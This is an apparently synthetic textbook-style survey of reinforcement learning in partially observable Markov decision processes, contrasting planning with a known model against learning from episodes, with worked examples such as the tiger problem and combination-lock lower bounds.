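# Reinforcement learning with hidden state: planning with a known model versus learning from interaction

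## The model, and the two problems it poses

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent acts in an environment, which changes in response and produces rewards along the way. The aim is to find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. Often the agent cannot see everything that matters. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with a robot that has a map of an office building but unreliable sensors. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but have no idea which floor it is on.

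The standard model of decision-making with hidden state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and operations researchers developed it and coined the acronym before it reached artificial intelligence. An agent that knows how its environment works only has to compute what to do, while one that doesn't must also learn how it works by acting in it. Hidden state makes both planning and learning harder, for different reasons and by very different amounts.

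### States, observations and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a fully observed model with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where H is the horizon. An episode starts in a state drawn from a distribution μ. At step h the agent sees the state s, takes an action a and collects a reward rₕ(s, a) between 0 and 1. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability Tₕ(s′ | s, a). Researchers call the model tabular when S and A are small enough for the rewards and transition probabilities to fit in a table.

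The next state depends only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property. An agent that can see the state therefore gains nothing by remembering how it got there. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) note in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that some policy that depends only on the current state and the step number is optimal among all policies, including those that use the full history. The step number matters because an investment that pays off in five steps is worthless with two steps left.

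A POMDP is an MDP with the state hidden. The agent receives one of O possible observations instead. In the version of Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, step h runs in this order:

1. The environment is in a state sₕ, which the agent does not see.
2. The environment emits an observation oₕ with probability Zₕ(oₕ | sₕ).
3. The agent collects the reward rₕ(oₕ).
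4. The agent chooses an action aₕ.
5. The environment moves to sₕ₊₁ with probability Tₕ(sₕ₊₁ | sₕ, aₕ).

The emission matrix contains the probabilities Zₕ(o | s), with a row for each observation and a column for each state. If the state can be determined from every observation, the POMDP is an MDP. Conventions vary a little. Kaelbling and colleagues let the reward depend on the state and the action, and their observation follows the action and may depend on it.

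What the agent has to go on at step h is its history,

τₕ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₕ₋₁, oₕ).

A policy π assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to every history. A memoryless policy uses only oₕ and the step number, while a history-dependent policy may use all of τₕ. The second class is much larger. With two actions and two observations, there are 2¹⁰ × 2⁹ = 524,288 possible histories at the tenth step. A history-dependent policy needs an entry for each of them, while a memoryless policy needs two entries at that step, one for each observation.

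The value of a policy is the expected total reward of an episode,

V(π) = E_π[r₁(o₁) + r₂(o₂) + … + r_H(o_H)],

and V⋆ is the largest value that any history-dependent policy achieves. A policy is ε-optimal if V(π) ≥ V⋆ − ε.

### The belief

An agent that knows the model can compress its history into a belief, the probability of each hidden state given everything seen and done so far. Suppose the belief is b, the agent takes action a at step h, and observation o follows. The new belief is

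b′(s′) = Zₕ₊₁(o | s′) · Σₛ Tₕ(s′ | s, a) b(s) / c.

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief. The factor in front gives more weight to states in which o was likely, and the constant c makes the result add up to 1.

The tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues gives a small case to work through. A tiger waits behind one of two doors, with equal probability. Listening leaves the tiger where it is and yields a reading, left or right, that is correct 85% of the time. After one reading of "left", the probability that the tiger is on the left is

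0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85.

A second "left" raises it to

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97.

If the second reading is "right" instead, the two cancel and the belief returns to 0.5.

The belief is a sufficient statistic: once the agent has computed it correctly, no further detail of the history improves its prediction of the current state or raises the reward it can expect. Kaelbling and colleagues use this to turn any POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs. The new MDP is fully observed, but it has a continuum of states, so a table with one entry per state no longer works. Updating the belief also requires T and Z. An agent that does not know them cannot compute its belief, so learning from interaction poses a different problem from planning with a known model.

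### Why the best policy may need the whole history

In the tiger problem, the reward is 10 for opening the door without the tiger, −100 for opening the other door, and −1 for listening. (Shifting and rescaling would bring these rewards into the usual range.) Suppose an episode has three actions, and before the last one the agent believes with probability p that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door then gives an average reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), which is better than listening again only when p is above 0.9. After one reading that places the tiger on the left, p is 0.85, and the average reward for opening is −6.5. After two such readings, it is about 6.7.

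So the best plan is to listen twice, then open a door if the readings agree and listen again if they don't. The readings agree with probability 0.745, and the plan has a value of about 2.7. A memoryless policy cannot carry out this plan because on the last step it has only the latest reading, so it cannot distinguish two "left" readings from a "right" followed by a "left". Its best option is to listen three times, for a value of −3.

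Remembering the last few readings is not enough in general. When the problem continues indefinitely and later rewards count for somewhat less, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two readings. Suppose the agent has heard left, right, left, right, left, left. Left leads by two, so the agent should open the right-hand door. With one extra "right" at the start, left leads by only one and the agent should listen again, although the last six readings are identical. A longer alternating stretch creates the same problem for any fixed window. A simple counter would be enough here, but its size depends on the sensor. At 65% accuracy, the required lead grows from two readings to five. In an MDP, the agent doesn't need to remember past readings, because the current state is enough to determine the best action.

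### Planning, learning, and the simulators in between

In planning, the agent receives the whole model: μ, every Tₕ, every Zₕ and the rewards. The task is to compute an optimal or ε-optimal policy. The agent plays no episodes, so the only resource counted is computing time. Kaelbling and colleagues study this problem throughout and assume a complete and correct model.

In learning, the agent knows the lists of possible states, actions and observations and the horizon, and in the setup of Jin and colleagues the reward function too, but not μ, T or Z. It plays episodes, choosing a policy for each in the light of the earlier ones, and finally outputs a policy π̂. The requirement is

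Pr[V(π̂) ≥ V⋆ − ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is a small allowed probability of failure. The main charge is for episodes, and the number that suffices is the sample complexity. Computing time is a separate charge, and the two can come apart badly. Under a condition on how informative the observations are, the learning algorithm of Jin and colleagues needs only polynomially many episodes, yet each round includes an optimisation that may not run in polynomial time.

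Many theorems on learning concern regret, which is the gap between V⋆ and the value of the policy played, summed over K episodes. A bound on regret gives a bound on sample complexity, because if the average regret per episode is below ε, a policy picked at random from the K played is within ε of optimal on average.

Access to a simulator falls between having the full model and having only episodes. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, define a generative model as a black box that takes any state and action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. This provides less information than the table of probabilities, which the agent must estimate by sampling, but more than ordinary experience, because the agent can sample from any state without working out how to reach it. In their view, this blurs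 the distinction between planning and learning.

How much a simulator blurs the line between planning and learning depends on which states the agent may query. Yin, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation*, distinguish random access, where the agent may query any state, from local access, where it may return only to states it has already visited. Their example is a simulated robot arm. A planner that freely chooses positions for all the objects tends to pick impossible ones, with objects passing through each other. Local access only requires saving a state and reloading it, which nearly any simulator can do. Online access, the most restrictive kind, only lets the agent restart from the beginning, as in learning from episodes. Yin and colleagues count simulator calls separately from arithmetic, much as learning theory counts episodes separately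 from computing time. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats local access as a convenient abstraction of planning, since an agent with a model can use the model as the simulator. In that paper, the simulator is available only during training, so the finished policy must run without it.

When the state is hidden, the problem description must also specify whether the simulator shows it. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, by Kearns, Mansour and Ng, assumes a simulator that does, but the resulting policy must work from observable histories alone. For example, the designer of a lift controller may have a simulator that tracks every waiting passenger, while the controller will know only which call buttons people have pressed.

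### The fully observed baseline

Both problems have satisfactory answers when the state is visible. Planning works backwards from the last step. Set V_{H+1}(s) = 0 for every state, and for h = H, H − 1, …, 1 compute

Qₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + Σ_{s′} Tₕ(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′), and Vₕ(s) = maxₐ Qₕ(s, a).

The best action in state s at step h is the one with the largest Qₕ(s, a). Q has HSA entries, each computed by summing over S states, so the computation grows as HS²A. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) show in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the fully observed problem can be solved in polynomial time, but that hiding the state makes it PSPACE-complete. They consider PSPACE-complete problems even less likely than NP-complete problems to have polynomial-time algorithms.

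For learning, a standard method called UCBVI runs the same computation on estimates. As *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the agent counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state and uses the frequencies in place of T. It adds to each reward a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries that action in that state more often, then follows the policy that looks best. The bonus leads the agent to try actions it has rarely tried. The method requires counting visits to states, which an agent in a POMDP cannot do.

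The sample complexity is known up to logarithmic factors. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, reach an ε-optimal policy in about

SAH³/ε² episodes

for every ε up to H. No algorithm can do better in the worst case, beyond logarithmic factors, and even random access to a simulator does not improve the order. Zamir and colleagues have since removed the surplus logarithms from the regret bound when the number of episodes is large.

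Such rates depend on how the rewards are scaled. Many papers on POMDPs, including *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023), scale the total reward of an episode to lie between 0 and 1. An error of ε then corresponds to εH on the old scale, and the rate becomes SAH/ε². If the transition probabilities are also the same at every step, the horizon drops out of the leading term. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) obtains SA/ε² plus a term of order S⁸A³/ε, again up to logarithms, with no H anywhere in the bound.

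Proofs that no algorithm can do better than a given bound compare environments that are hard to tell apart, so they need a measure of how different two distributions P and Q are. The total variation distance, ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. For the tiger sensor's readings under the two states, it is 0.7. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σₓ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), is the average evidence for P over Q in one draw from P. It adds up over independent draws, so it is well suited to calculating how many draws a learner needs.

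Domingues and colleagues use this tool to prove their lower bound. Their agent waits in a starting state for as long as it likes, up to a deadline, then walks down a tree to a leaf of its choice and takes one action there. It lands in a good state or a bad state and stays there until the episode ends. The bad state gives no reward, and the good state gives 1 per step from a fixed step onwards. That step is late enough that the agent misses no reward by waiting, and early enough to leave a fixed share of the episode for collecting it. The two states are equally likely, except that one combination of departure time, leaf and action raises the chance of the good state by a small amount η. There are on the order of HSA combinations. Reaching the good state gives a total reward on the order of H, so an agent that misses the right combination loses about ηH, and it has to detect an η of about ε/H.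 Each try at a combination contributes a KL divergence of roughly 2η², so reliable detection takes on the order of 1/η² = H²/ε² tries. Multiplying by the number of combinations gives H³SA/ε². If the transitions are the same at every step, the choice of departure time no longer multiplies the number of combinations to test, and the bound falls to H²SA/ε².

Each quantity in these rates is raised to a small power. Jin and colleagues prove that when the state is hidden and no condition is placed on the observations, learning can take on the order of A^(H−1) episodes, even when S and O are small constants.

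## Planning when the model is known

Planning in a POMDP amounts to planning in the fully observed MDP over beliefs. Let Pr(o | b, a) be the probability that observation o follows action a when the belief is b (this is the constant c in the belief update), and let b′ be the updated belief. The backward computation is the same as for an ordinary MDP. Set V_H(b) = 0 for every belief, and for h = H − 1, …, 1 compute

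Vₕ(b) = maxₐ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) · [rₕ₊₁(o) + Vₕ₊₁(b′)].

Here Vₕ(b) is the largest expected reward from the steps after h. Each evaluation takes little computation, but the planner must choose a finite set of beliefs to evaluate.

The planner can consider only the beliefs that arise from the starting distribution. This method is exact because every history leads to one belief, but its running time grows as (OA)^H, as Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) note in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*. With two actions, two observations and 50 steps, (OA)^H is about 10³⁰. Alternatively, the planner can lay a grid over the set of all beliefs and round each belief to the nearest grid point. The running time is then (poly(H)/ε)^S, where poly(H) is a polynomial in H. If every probability has to be a multiple of 0.01, the grid has 101 points for two states and about 4 × 10¹² for ten.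 Researchers call the exponential growth in H the curse of history and the exponential growth in S the curse of dimensionality.

### How hard the general problem is

The PSPACE-completeness result in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* makes it unlikely that a cleverer method avoids both. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A standard example is deciding whether a formula of the form "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that …" is true, where the ellipsis stands for a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several conditions on the variables to hold.

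The hardness proof turns such a formula into a POMDP. The environment draws one clause at random and hides it. The agent then sets the "there is" variables one at a time, while the environment sets the "for every" variables at random and shows the agent their values. At the end, the agent receives a penalty if the hidden clause is false. Because the agent never learns which clause was drawn, it can be sure of avoiding the penalty only by making every clause true, whatever the random values are. The best value is therefore 0 exactly when the formula is true, so a planner that computes the best value also decides whether the formula is true.

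Even with unlimited time to compute a policy in advance, the agent must still be able to store and run it. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that some optimal policies have no description of polynomial length, unless two complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are equal. Golowich and colleagues extended this result to approximately optimal policies and descriptions of quasi-polynomial length, under a similar assumption.

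A memoryless policy is short, but finding the best one is still NP-hard. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) show why in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, using a construction from 3SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all m clauses of a formula, each with three conditions. The environment again draws a clause at random and hides it. This time the agent sees the same observation at every step, and its action at step i sets variable i, so a policy is an assignment of values to the variables. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, the agent can always satisfy the hidden clause; otherwise, every policy fails with probability at least 1/m.

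A gap of 1/m is small, so Lusena and colleagues chain m² copies of the environment together and pay a reward of 1 only if the agent passes them all. When no assignment satisfies the formula, the best value falls to

(1 − 1/m)^(m²) ≤ e^(−m),

which for ten clauses is below 0.00005. An algorithm that guaranteed any fixed fraction of the best value would tell this case apart from a value of 1, and so would solve 3SAT. For policies that ignore even the step number, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result as good as the average policy of that kind, unless P = NP.

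Approximation is even harder for history-dependent policies. Lusena and colleagues show that approximating the optimal value to within a fixed fraction in polynomial time is possible only if P = PSPACE. They start from a version of the formula problem in which the best probability of success is either very close to 1 or very close to 0, so even a rough estimate of the value is enough to tell the two cases apart. The original PSPACE construction isn't enough to prove this result, because a bad policy may incur the penalty only under one rare combination of random values, which can make its loss exponentially small. Golowich and colleagues point out that Lusena and colleagues' proof also applies to a fixed additive error when each reward lies between 0 and 1.

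These theorems concern guarantees that hold for every POMDP. Lusena and colleagues stress that a fast algorithm may still do well on many problems, and designers have long used heuristics without guarantees. One heuristic is to act as if the most likely state were the true one. In the tiger problem, an agent following this rule never has a reason to listen, and it opens a door after a single reading, for an average reward of −6.5.

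### Better sensors help only approximate planning

The constructions above use observations that carry no information about the hidden clause, but exact planning remains hard even when the sensors are informative. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) modifies the PSPACE construction so that the agent sees the true state with probability ½ at every step. With positive probability the agent never sees the state, and a policy that does badly in that case has a value below 0. The best value is therefore still 0 exactly when the formula is true.

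Bovy and colleagues also collect the results for exact planning over a finite horizon:

| What the agent sees at each step | Complexity of exact planning |
|---|---|
| The state | Polynomial time |
| Nothing | NP-complete |
| The state with some probability, otherwise nothing | NP-complete |
| The state with some probability, otherwise an ordinary observation | PSPACE-complete |
| An ordinary observation | PSPACE-complete |

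The third row is easier than the fourth because each time the agent sees the state, this removes all earlier uncertainty. Until it next sees the state, its belief depends only on the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since. In the fourth row, its belief also depends on the observations in between, and there are exponentially many possible sequences of them.

The argument of Bovy and colleagues depends on never seeing the state, which has a probability of about one in a million over 20 steps. A planner that is allowed a loss of ε can ignore histories in which this happens, so the result does not rule out approximate planning with informative sensors.

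The finite horizon also matters. When the agent acts indefinitely and later rewards count for less, no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy reaches a given value. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) shows that even approximating the best average reward over an unlimited run is EXPTIME-complete when the environment sometimes reveals the state. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on any unproved assumption.

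### When old history fades

Golowich and colleagues identify a condition on the sensors that makes approximate planning much faster. Write Zb for the distribution of the next observation when the belief is b, and ‖x‖₁ for the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x. An emission matrix Z is γ-observable if

‖Zb − Zb′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁ for all beliefs b and b′.

In words, two beliefs that differ by some amount must predict observations that differ by at least γ times that amount. For the tiger sensor, γ is 0.7. A sensor that reports the true state with probability γ and a uniformly random state otherwise is γ-observable, because the random reports contribute equally to both sides and cancel. (Work on learning uses a close relative, α-revealing observations.)

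The condition does not restrict the transitions. Earlier proofs that a short memory is enough assumed that every action mixes the states quickly. A designer usually cannot arrange that, but can often add or improve sensors.

Observability makes the belief depend less and less on the distant past. Suppose one observer of the tiger problem starts out 90% sure that the tiger is on the left and another starts at 50%. The absolute difference between their beliefs, summed over the two possible tiger positions, is 0.8. After two "left" readings, the first observer is at 99.7% and the second at 97.0%, and the difference has fallen to about 0.05.

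To prove that this happens in general, Golowich and colleagues compare the true belief b with an approximate belief b′ that was uniform some steps ago and has used the same actions and observations since. At the outset the KL divergence between them is at most log S. A transition cannot increase it. An observation changes it, on average, to

KL(b ‖ b′) − KL(Zb ‖ Zb′).

By a standard inequality, the subtracted term is at least ½‖Zb − Zb′‖₁², which is at least (γ²/2)‖b − b′‖₁². The two beliefs therefore get closer on average, though a misleading observation can briefly move them further apart.

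This simple argument gives a rate that is too slow. To bring the expected difference down to δ, it needs a window of about 1/(γ²δ) steps. Errors accumulate over the episode, so δ has to be well below 1/H, and the window would be longer than the episode itself. With a different measure of divergence and a much longer proof, Golowich and colleagues show that the difference shrinks exponentially, at least as fast as a constant times

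S(1 − γ⁴/2⁴⁰)ᵗ

after t steps. A window of length L proportional to log(SH/ε)/γ⁴ is then enough. The constant 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion, so the theorem describes how the window grows with the size of the problem and is no guide to how long a window to use in practice.

The planning algorithm follows directly. For every step and every sequence of the last L actions and observations, it computes the belief that would result if the agent had been completely uncertain L steps ago. It then runs the backward computation on these approximate beliefs. There are about (OA)^L sequences at each step, which gives a running time of

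H(OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴)

for some constant C. If γ is fixed and all the sizes are around n, this is quasi-polynomial, growing roughly like n^(log n). For n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

This result bounds the average loss, so fixed windows can still fail on rare sequences of readings, as they do in the tiger problem. Ten readings that cancel in successive pairs have a probability of about 0.1%, and longer runs are rarer.

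The method also avoids the curse of dimensionality because its approximation only has to be close to the true belief on average. Golowich and colleagues describe an environment with m states whose sensor shows the state half the time and is blank otherwise, and where the agent can move probability from any state to any other. After a long run of blanks, the belief can be almost anything, so a grid that comes close to every reachable belief needs exponentially many points. But long runs of blanks are improbable, so a much smaller set of beliefs comes close to the true belief on average.

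### Why quasi-polynomial time is probably the limit

Golowich and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis holds that no algorithm solves 3SAT in subexponential time, 2^(o(n)), where n is the number of variables.

Their construction is a long series of trials. In each trial the environment draws a clause at random, and the agent sets all n variables, in √(n/γ) blocks of √(γn) variables each. The sensor shows the full state, including the clause, with probability γ, and a random state otherwise. An agent that sees the clause early can satisfy it whether or not the formula is satisfiable. But with probability at least e^(−2√(γn)), every observation in a trial is random, and the agent must choose its assignment without knowing the clause. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the agent then fails with probability at least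 1/m. Golowich and colleagues set the number of trials to e^(2√(γn)) times a factor polynomial in n, and reward the agent only if it passes them all. The best value is 1 for a satisfiable formula and at most ½ for an unsatisfiable one.

The size K of this POMDP, meaning the largest of S, A, O and H, is also about e^(2√(γn)), so n is on the order of (log K)²/γ. An algorithm whose running time is K raised to an exponent that grows more slowly than (log K)/γ would therefore solve 3SAT in time 2^(o(n)). For a fixed γ, this lower bound matches the upper bound, but the exponent has a factor of 1/γ in the lower bound and 1/γ⁴ in the algorithm's upper bound.

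The hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP and remains unproven. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) still states the lower bound as conditional on it.

Observability has to compare beliefs and not just states. Under the same hypothesis, planning can take time exponential in a power of SAOH/ε even when any two states produce clearly different observations. Golowich and colleagues show this by representing each clause with a pair of states, one of which emits symbols from half of the alphabet and the other from the remaining half. Any two states are then easy to distinguish statistically, but a belief split evenly within a pair gives every symbol the same probability, whichever clause the pair represents.

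### Planning with a decoder

Observability fails whenever there are fewer observations than states, because some pair of different beliefs must then predict the same observations. It is also hard to check. Dobson and colleagues prove that computing the largest valid γ for a given emission matrix is NP-hard. They propose a condition that avoids both problems.

A decoder is a rule that looks at a single observation o and names state s with probability D(s | o). An emission matrix is ρ-decodable if some decoder satisfies

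Σₒ Z(o | s) D(s | o) ≥ ρ for every state s,

so that it names the true state with probability at least ρ, whichever state that is. Take a building with four rooms, two red and two blue, and a sensor that shows only the colour. A decoder that picks at random between the two rooms of that colour is right half the time, and no decoder can guarantee more, so ρ = 0.5. Any sensor is 1/S-decodable, since a decoder can guess among all the states, so the condition is useful only when ρ stays well above 1/S as the number of states grows.

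The constraints above are linear in the entries of D, so the planner can find the best decoder in polynomial time by using linear programming to maximise ρ.

If the agent knew that the decoder had just identified the right room, it could forget everything earlier. In the building, the probability of seven wrong guesses in a row is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. The decoder has therefore almost certainly been right at least once in the last seven steps, but the agent doesn't know at which step.

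To deal with the unknown time, Dobson and colleagues describe the sensor and decoder as if an invisible coin decided what happens at each step. The coin comes up heads with probability ρ/2, independently of the state and of everything earlier. If it comes up heads, the guess is correct. If it comes up tails, the observation and the guess are drawn from a leftover distribution, and the guess may be right or wrong. They choose this distribution to keep the overall probabilities the same as before, so nothing changes for the agent. Heads is equally likely in every state, even though the decoder's actual success rate may vary from state to state.

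Using the coin simplifies the analysis but requires a longer window. With ρ = 0.5, the coin lands heads a quarter of the time. The probability of 16 tails in a row is 0.75¹⁶, slightly above 1%, so getting below 1% takes a window of 17 steps, compared with seven when counting the decoder's own mistakes.

Now suppose that the last heads came q steps ago. The guess at that step was correct, so the agent can start from certainty about that state and apply the belief update for the q actions and observations that followed, using the tails distribution. Call the result φ_q. The agent doesn't know q, but it can keep a probability w_q for each possible value, and its belief is the mixture

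b = Σ_q w_q φ_q.

In the building, the term for q = 0 puts all its probability on the room the decoder just returned. The term for q = 1 starts from the room the decoder returned one step earlier and accounts for one move since then. Each φ_q depends only on recent steps, so older history affects the belief only through the weights.

The weights are easy to update. After a new action and observation, the weight for q = 0 is proportional to ρ/2 times the probability of that observation and guess given heads. Every other possibility ages by one step, and its weight is multiplied by 1 − ρ/2 and by the probability of the new observation and guess given tails. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1.

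Two approximations turn this into a finite table:

1. The planner considers only the last L steps. It treats an episode as over, with no further reward, if L tails occur in a row. This lowers the best value by at most H²(1 − ρ/2)^L.
2. It rounds the weights to a grid, with a total error of at most η = ε/(8H²) each time. One rounding changes the expected future reward by at most Hη, so over the whole episode the loss is at most H²η in computing the plan and as much again in carrying it out.

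With L equal to (2/ρ) log(4H²/ε), rounded up, each approximation costs at most ε/4. (If that exceeds H, the planner uses L = H.) The table has an entry for every step, every sequence of the last L actions, observations and guesses, and every grid point for the weights. The planner fills it in by the usual backward computation. At the end it replaces the decoder's random guesses by fixed ones, choosing them one at a time so that the value never falls. The total running time is at most a polynomial in the size of the input times

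(C₁AOSH/ε)^(C₂ log(C₃H/ε)/ρ)

for constants C₁, C₂ and C₃. For a fixed ρ this is quasi-polynomial.

As with the short-window algorithm, the guarantee only limits how fast the computation grows. In the building with two actions, a horizon of 100 and ε = 1, L is 43. The grid for the weights alone has more than 10²⁰⁰ points, far more than the about 10⁶⁰ complete histories that could be enumerated instead.

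### What decodability adds

Dobson and colleagues prove that every γ-observable sensor is at least γ²/9-decodable, by constructing a decoder from an approximate inverse of the emission matrix. The bound is loose, since for the tiger sensor it gives 0.05, while guessing the state that the reading indicates gives 0.85. But a fixed γ still guarantees a fixed ρ, so their algorithm gives another proof that observable POMDPs allow quasi-polynomial planning. For the same reason, the lower bound under the Exponential Time Hypothesis also applies to decodable POMDPs.

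The converse fails for the four-room building, which is ½-decodable but not γ-observable for any positive γ, because the sensor cannot distinguish the two red rooms. An earlier polynomial-time method by Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko covered sensors like this one, where each observation fits only a few states, but it required the observation to be a fixed function of the state. Decodability also allows noise. Decodability excludes the hard environments with paired states, where no decoder can guarantee a success rate above 1/m.

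The new algorithm also works when the influence of old history doesn't fade quickly. Dobson and colleagues construct an environment with two groups of states and no movement between them. Half the time, the observation narrows the state down to one candidate in each group. Otherwise, it gives only a faint hint about which group the state is in. An observer who doesn't initially know the group needs on the order of S steps to identify it, so a window of logarithmic length is too short. The sensor is nevertheless ρ-decodable with a ρ that doesn't shrink as S grows. The weights w store the accumulated evidence about the group, so the agent doesn't have to remember the observations behind it.

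Where both algorithms apply, neither is always better. The short-window method's running time grows more slowly with the horizon, but the decoder method has an exponent proportional to 1/γ², with γ²/9 substituted for ρ, compared with 1/γ⁴ for the short-window method. For fixed γ or ρ and a fixed error, both require the agent to store on the order of (log K)² bits while it acts. Dobson and colleagues leave open whether less memory would be enough.

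Both also need the model. The short-window idea extends to an agent without one, but that agent has to play episodes to gather the missing information. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) gives a quasi-polynomial learning algorithm for this case.

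## Learning by trial: why hidden state can require exponentially many episodes

In some environments, an agent without a model learns almost nothing from each episode. The standard example is the combination lock, which gives a reward only after one exact sequence of actions. The idea comes from automata theory. Yannakakis (2006) credits Moore with a version for identifying an unknown machine from its responses to inputs. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (Ron and Rubinfeld, 1997) traces the lock's use in learning theory to a 1981 paper by Angluin.

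### A lock with hidden state

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest version for POMDPs, which has a good state and a bad state at each step. The episode starts in the good state. At each of the first H − 1 steps, one action keeps the agent in the good state, and any other action sends it to the bad state, where it stays until the episode ends. The right action may differ from step to step. Both states emit the same observation before the last step, so the agent cannot tell whether it has already made a mistake. At the last step it sees the state and receives a reward of 1 if the state is good.

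The best policy plays the H − 1 right actions in order and has a value of 1. Every other one of the A^(H−1) possible sequences earns nothing.

With two available actions and 21 steps, the combination is 20 actions long. An agent that has the model can use the transition probabilities to look up which action leads from each good state to the next. This takes 20 look-ups and no episodes.

If the agent lacks the model but sees the state, it can find the right actions one at a time. After each guess, it sees whether it is still in the good state. A wrong guess ruins the episode, but it also reveals the right action, since there are only two. The agent therefore fails at most once per step and opens the lock by the 21st episode. On average it needs 11 episodes, because each guess has a 50% chance of being right.

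If the state is hidden, an agent learns from a failed episode only that at least one of its 20 actions was wrong. This rules out just one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. Even if the agent never repeats a sequence, it has to try half of them, 524,288, for a 50% chance of success.

| | Episodes, H = 21 | Episodes, H = 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Known model | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown model, visible state (at most) | 21 | 41 |
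| Unknown model, hidden state (for an even chance) | 524,288 | about 5.5 × 10¹¹ |

At one episode per second, the hidden lock takes about six days at the shorter horizon and about 17,000 years at the longer one.

Locks with visible state also serve as hard cases, but they are only mildly hard. In *Reinforcement Learning on MDPs*, Langford uses one in which a wrong action sends the agent back to the start, and concludes that exploring an MDP can take on the order of HSA actions. Seeing the state helps only an agent that uses it. An agent that chooses every action at random opens the 20-action lock about once in a million episodes, whether or not the state is visible.

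### Why no algorithm can do better

The lower bound has a short proof. Let N = A^(H−1), and suppose the combination is drawn uniformly at random from the N sequences. Consider a deterministic learning algorithm.

1. As long as every episode fails, the agent's records contain only its own actions, uninformative observations and zero rewards. Its next attempt therefore doesn't depend on the combination. Until the first success it works through a list that it could have written down in advance.
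2. After T episodes it has tried at most T different sequences, so the probability that it has found the combination is at most T/N.
3. If it has not found the combination, it must still output a policy. The value of that policy is the probability that it plays the right sequence. These probabilities add up to at most 1 over all N sequences, so the value can reach ¾ for at most one possible combination.
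4. The probability of ending with a ¼-optimal policy is therefore at most (T + 1)/N. To make this at least ½, the agent needs T ≥ N/2 − 1.

An algorithm that makes random choices is a random mixture of deterministic ones, so the same bound applies to it. Because the bound holds on average over the combinations, at least one combination is that hard for any given algorithm. For the 20-action lock, the minimum is 524,287 episodes, which is one fewer than half the number of sequences because the agent can output its last guess without testing it.

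In this argument, the lock is a multi-armed bandit, a set of options (arms) with unknown rewards that an agent can learn about only by trying them. Each arm is a whole sequence of actions, and only one of the A^(H−1) arms gives a reward. Even if two sequences share their first 19 actions, the agent learns nothing about one from trying the other, except that at most one of them is rewarded. Domingues and colleagues' lower bound for fully observed problems also relies on one special combination hidden among many, but the number of combinations there is on the order of HSA.

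A lower bound on the number of episodes does not convert directly into one on regret. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) therefore modifies the lock to prove a regret bound as well. With two visible states, by contrast, the lower bound on regret over K episodes in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is on the order of

min{√(H³AK), HK},

which grows only polynomially with the horizon.

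### More observations, or a better-conditioned sensor

The lock's sensor is blank. Jin and colleagues show that neither adding more distinct readings nor making the readings differ more sharply is enough on its own to rule out needing exponentially many episodes. They measure how sharply the readings differ by σ_min(Z), the smallest singular value of the emission matrix Z. When Z has at least as many rows as columns, this is the smallest factor by which Z can change the length of a vector. A value near zero means that two quite different beliefs can predict nearly the same observations.

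They state two propositions, in which Ω(A^(H−1)) means at least a constant times A^(H−1):

- **Proposition 1.** For any algorithm there is an overcomplete POMDP (S > O), with S and O small constants and σ_min(Zₕ) = 1 at every step, where the algorithm needs Ω(A^(H−1)) episodes to be sure of finding a ¼-optimal policy with probability ½ or more.
- **Proposition 2.** The same holds for some undercomplete POMDP (S ≤ O), again with S and O small constants, if the singular values are unrestricted.

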